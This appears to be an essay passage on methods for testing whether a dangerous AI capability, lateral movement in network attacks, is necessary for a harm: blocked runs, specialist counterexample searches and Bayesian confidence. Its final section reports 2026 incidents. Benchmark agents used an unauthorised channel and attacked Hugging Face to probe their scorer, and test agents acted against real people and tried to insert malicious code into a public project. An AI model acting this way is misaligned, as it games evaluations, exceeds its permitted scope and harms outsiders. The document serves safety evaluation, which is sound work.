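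Filtering the training data is a cleaner method, since it keeps the knowledge out of the model from the start. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that filtering is harder to undo by fine-tuning than later unlearning, and that actively suppressing the knowledge during initial training works better still. In their test on a small model, regaining medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text after suppression as after filtering alone. But the evaluator would have to train a model from scratch for the necessity experiment, and a filter that discards whole documents can also discard useful material. Durable removal matters more to a regulator who wants developers to withhold C than to the evaluator, because anyone able to fine-tune the model could undo a superficial removal.

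If a blocked run succeeds and the transcript shows no C, the model has found a substitute. Substitutes may be slow, so a model that needs two hours with C might need ten without it and fail under an eight-hour limit. The evaluator should therefore give blocked runs extra time, or say that her result holds only for runs of up to eight hours.

Even removing a capability perfectly can mislead if the tasks don't include a substitute for it, such as an accomplice or a telephone call. *When Observation Beats Experiment* illustrates this with an imaginary strain of purple rats. Researchers stop the rats from producing a chemical, X, and the purple disappears, so X looks necessary. But the pigment can come from high levels of either X or another chemical, Y, so a rat with plenty of Y would be purple without any X.

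### Testing systems that never had the capability

Dul's other way of choosing cases is to take cases without the condition and look for the outcome, which requires no blocking. The evaluator could run the suite on models that fail a separate test of C, or ask people with no hacking skills to divert a payment from a simulated company.

Existing experiments may already contain such cases. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that studies of harmful AI assistance compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. The people working alone may use search engines and other ordinary resources. If one of them completes the task, the harm doesn't require an AI system, and if that person never used lateral movement, it doesn't require C either. ERIM calls this use of an untreated group a "non-necessity test".

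Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that can't do C usually can't do much else. Suppose five small models without C attempt all 60 tasks and fail all 300 times. The evaluator should compare them with five models of similar general ability that do have C. If those models succeed three times, the comparison is weak evidence, because even if C made no difference, all three successes would fall in the group with C about one time in eight. If they succeed 60 times, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

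The most informative system would be strong at everything except C. A fraud investigator who has never broken into a network is a human example. Ability profiles like those of Zhou and colleagues might help the evaluator find such a system.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They ask researchers to show that any effect lies within limits set beforehand, and don't accept "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. If the evaluator would worry about a system that succeeds without C in 1% of attempts, she needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such success.

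### Paying experts to break the claim

To find a route that never reached the server, the evaluator can pay specialists to invent one. They should know the claim they are trying to disprove, but they should not see the suite, because people who have just read 60 network attacks are likely to propose another one.

Suppose a regulator wants to rely on the claim that no outsider can divert a company's payment without lateral movement. The same limits on feasibility apply as before: at least a 1% chance of success within 30 days for less than $100,000. The evaluator has $150,000 to test the claim:

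| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Eight specialists for 100 hours each at $150 an hour | $120,000 |
| Building and running the tasks they propose | $20,000 |
| Prize for the first confirmed counterexample | $10,000 |

The specialists work in four pairs, one each from network security, payment fraud, accounting and building security, and the pairs have no contact with one another. If a route without C exists, and each pair has an independent 30% chance of finding one, there is a 76% chance that at least one pair will succeed. With four pairs of network specialists who think alike, the chance might be little better than 30%.

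Before the search begins, the evaluator writes down the company's defences and what counts as a diverted payment and as C, and both a supporter and a critic of the claim approve the definitions. When a pair proposes a task, a tester tries the route five times against a simulated company. Two judges who don't know which pair proposed the task read the records separately. The route is a counterexample if both judges find a success without C and no flaw in the simulation that explains the success.

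One success in five attempts is good evidence that a route is feasible, because a route with less than a 1% chance of success would succeed at least once less than 5% of the time. Five failures don't rule a route out, since a route with a 1% chance would fail all five times about 95% of the time.

The simulation itself needs checking. In the telephone route, the person playing the employee who answers may be more or less suspicious than a real employee. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that results on safe stand-in tasks do not always predict real-world results. They propose measuring how similar tasks are, and relying on a stand-in only after it has predicted performance on other tasks close to it.

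The search stops when the judges confirm a counterexample or the money runs out. The evaluator may not stop early because a first month without a counterexample has convinced her that none exists, or extend the search because she dislikes the result. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance with a national AI institute, which would restrict access to them and arrange an independent review of the methods. The institute could store the proposed routes with the plans.

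If the telephone call works, supporters of the claim may want to revise it. Dul allows a researcher to broaden the condition or narrow the outcome, as well as limit the domain. For example, people in one building can meet online over a local network, which refutes the claim that online meetings require an internet connection. The researcher could broaden the condition to any digital network or narrow the outcome to public meetings. In the payment example, the evaluator could broaden C to "gaining the trust of a person or a computer", but Dul warns that a very broad condition explains little. Any revised claim needs its own search, because the specialists have not tried to break it.

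Now suppose the specialists find nothing. How much this counts depends on s, the chance that they would have found a route without C if one existed. By Bayes' rule, with N again standing for the claim that C is necessary:

P(N | nothing found) = P(N) / [P(N) + (1 − P(N)) × (1 − s)]

For someone who was 50% confident before the search, the results are:

| Chance of finding an existing route (s) | Confidence after finding none |
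|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 95% |

The budget isn't in the formula. A million dollars spent on people who would never think of the telephone leaves s close to zero.

The evaluator can estimate s with practice claims. She gives the pairs ten already refuted necessity claims about other harms and sees how many they can refute with the same time and money. If they manage six, s is about 0.6, and her confidence after an unsuccessful search is about 71%. With only ten claims, however, the 95% range for s runs from about 0.26 to 0.88, so her confidence could be anywhere from 58% to 89%. The estimate is probably also too high, because every practice claim has a counterexample that somebody was able to find.

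### Trying other tasks and later models

An easier way to avoid depending on one colleague's habits is to repeat the study on tasks from a different sampling frame. If the first suite came from a course on network attacks, the second could come from fraud complaints or from court records like those Song and Qi used. The new source should share no tasks with the first, and the routes it leaves out should be different from those the first leaves out. If both suites require a sandbox, they may give the same result only because both exclude routes that use a telephone call.

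Later models provide a different check, because what is necessary can change over time. Dul illustrates this with World Bank data on national income and life expectancy. In 1960, the highest life expectancy for a country with an income of about $1,000 per person was around 60 years, but by 2023 it was around 75. A researcher in 1960 could have used the data to support the claim that a country needs more than $1,000 per person to reach a life expectancy of 70, but the 2023 data contradict it.

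When a stronger model appears, the evaluator should begin with the 36 tasks that the first model failed, since she has never seen a successful route through any of them. She should also repeat the blocked runs, because a stronger model may find a substitute that the first one missed.

Repeating everything for each new model would be slow and expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a new model's benchmark scores to forecast how much it would help people do harm, and running new experiments only as spot checks or when a forecast crosses a danger threshold. Such a forecast could help the evaluator decide when to repeat her tests, but it couldn't replace them, because the 24 successes it would be based on all used C and so provide no data on success without it.

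### Harm outside the written tasks

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents looked for routes that nobody had written into a task. The first began in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a specified software flaw. A report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though none of their tasks called for it. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked, because many of them had tasks that were impossible as set. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, OpenAI says that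 no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

The attack partly succeeded. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that hundreds of agents used the intrusion to obtain data, although the investigation did not cover how far the intrusion went. ITWeb reports that, by OpenAI's account, none of this improved the agents' scores, which was their larger aim. An evaluator who read only the attempts that solved their assigned tasks could therefore have missed the intrusion. But the 700 agents worked together on a single attack, so for a necessity claim they are closer to one observation than to 700.

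The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the second incident, which occurred during the institute's own tests of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The institute notes that the actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

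The most serious attempts failed. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. Some other actions had a limited effect, but AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The 10 runs therefore show what agents can attempt under those conditions, but they are weak evidence of how often agents would do so elsewhere.

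Neither incident can refute a necessity claim until someone checks whether its route used the capability. To use the Hugging Face attack against the claim about lateral movement, an analyst would have to define the harm, confirm that the agents achieved it, and check whether they moved from one computer to another on the way. If they did, the attack is one more success that used lateral movement, and if they did not, it refutes only claims whose population includes the attack. The failed attempts in the AISI tests cannot be counterexamples, because a counterexample has to succeed.

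The incidents show that evaluators cannot tell from a list of tasks which routes agents will try. AISI now plans to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run. This makes the tests safer but also closes off some of the routes that evaluators need when they search for counterexamples. Evaluators could have human specialists try those routes, with the consent of everyone involved.

The follow-up studies also suggest that the necessity experiment could be improved by restarting models partway through a task. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) explains that AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its earlier actions and let it continue from there. When AISI edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person, the rate of attack did not fall. Anthropic also restarted runs from a particular point. Kumari (2026),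 in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Given such large differences, an evaluator can't assume that one model's choice of route predicts another's.

She could use the same technique on her 24 successes by restarting each one just before the model first used C, with C blocked. This would save time and avoid failures at the login page that are unrelated to C. But by then the model may already have chosen a plan that depends on C, so she would also need some full runs with C blocked from the start.
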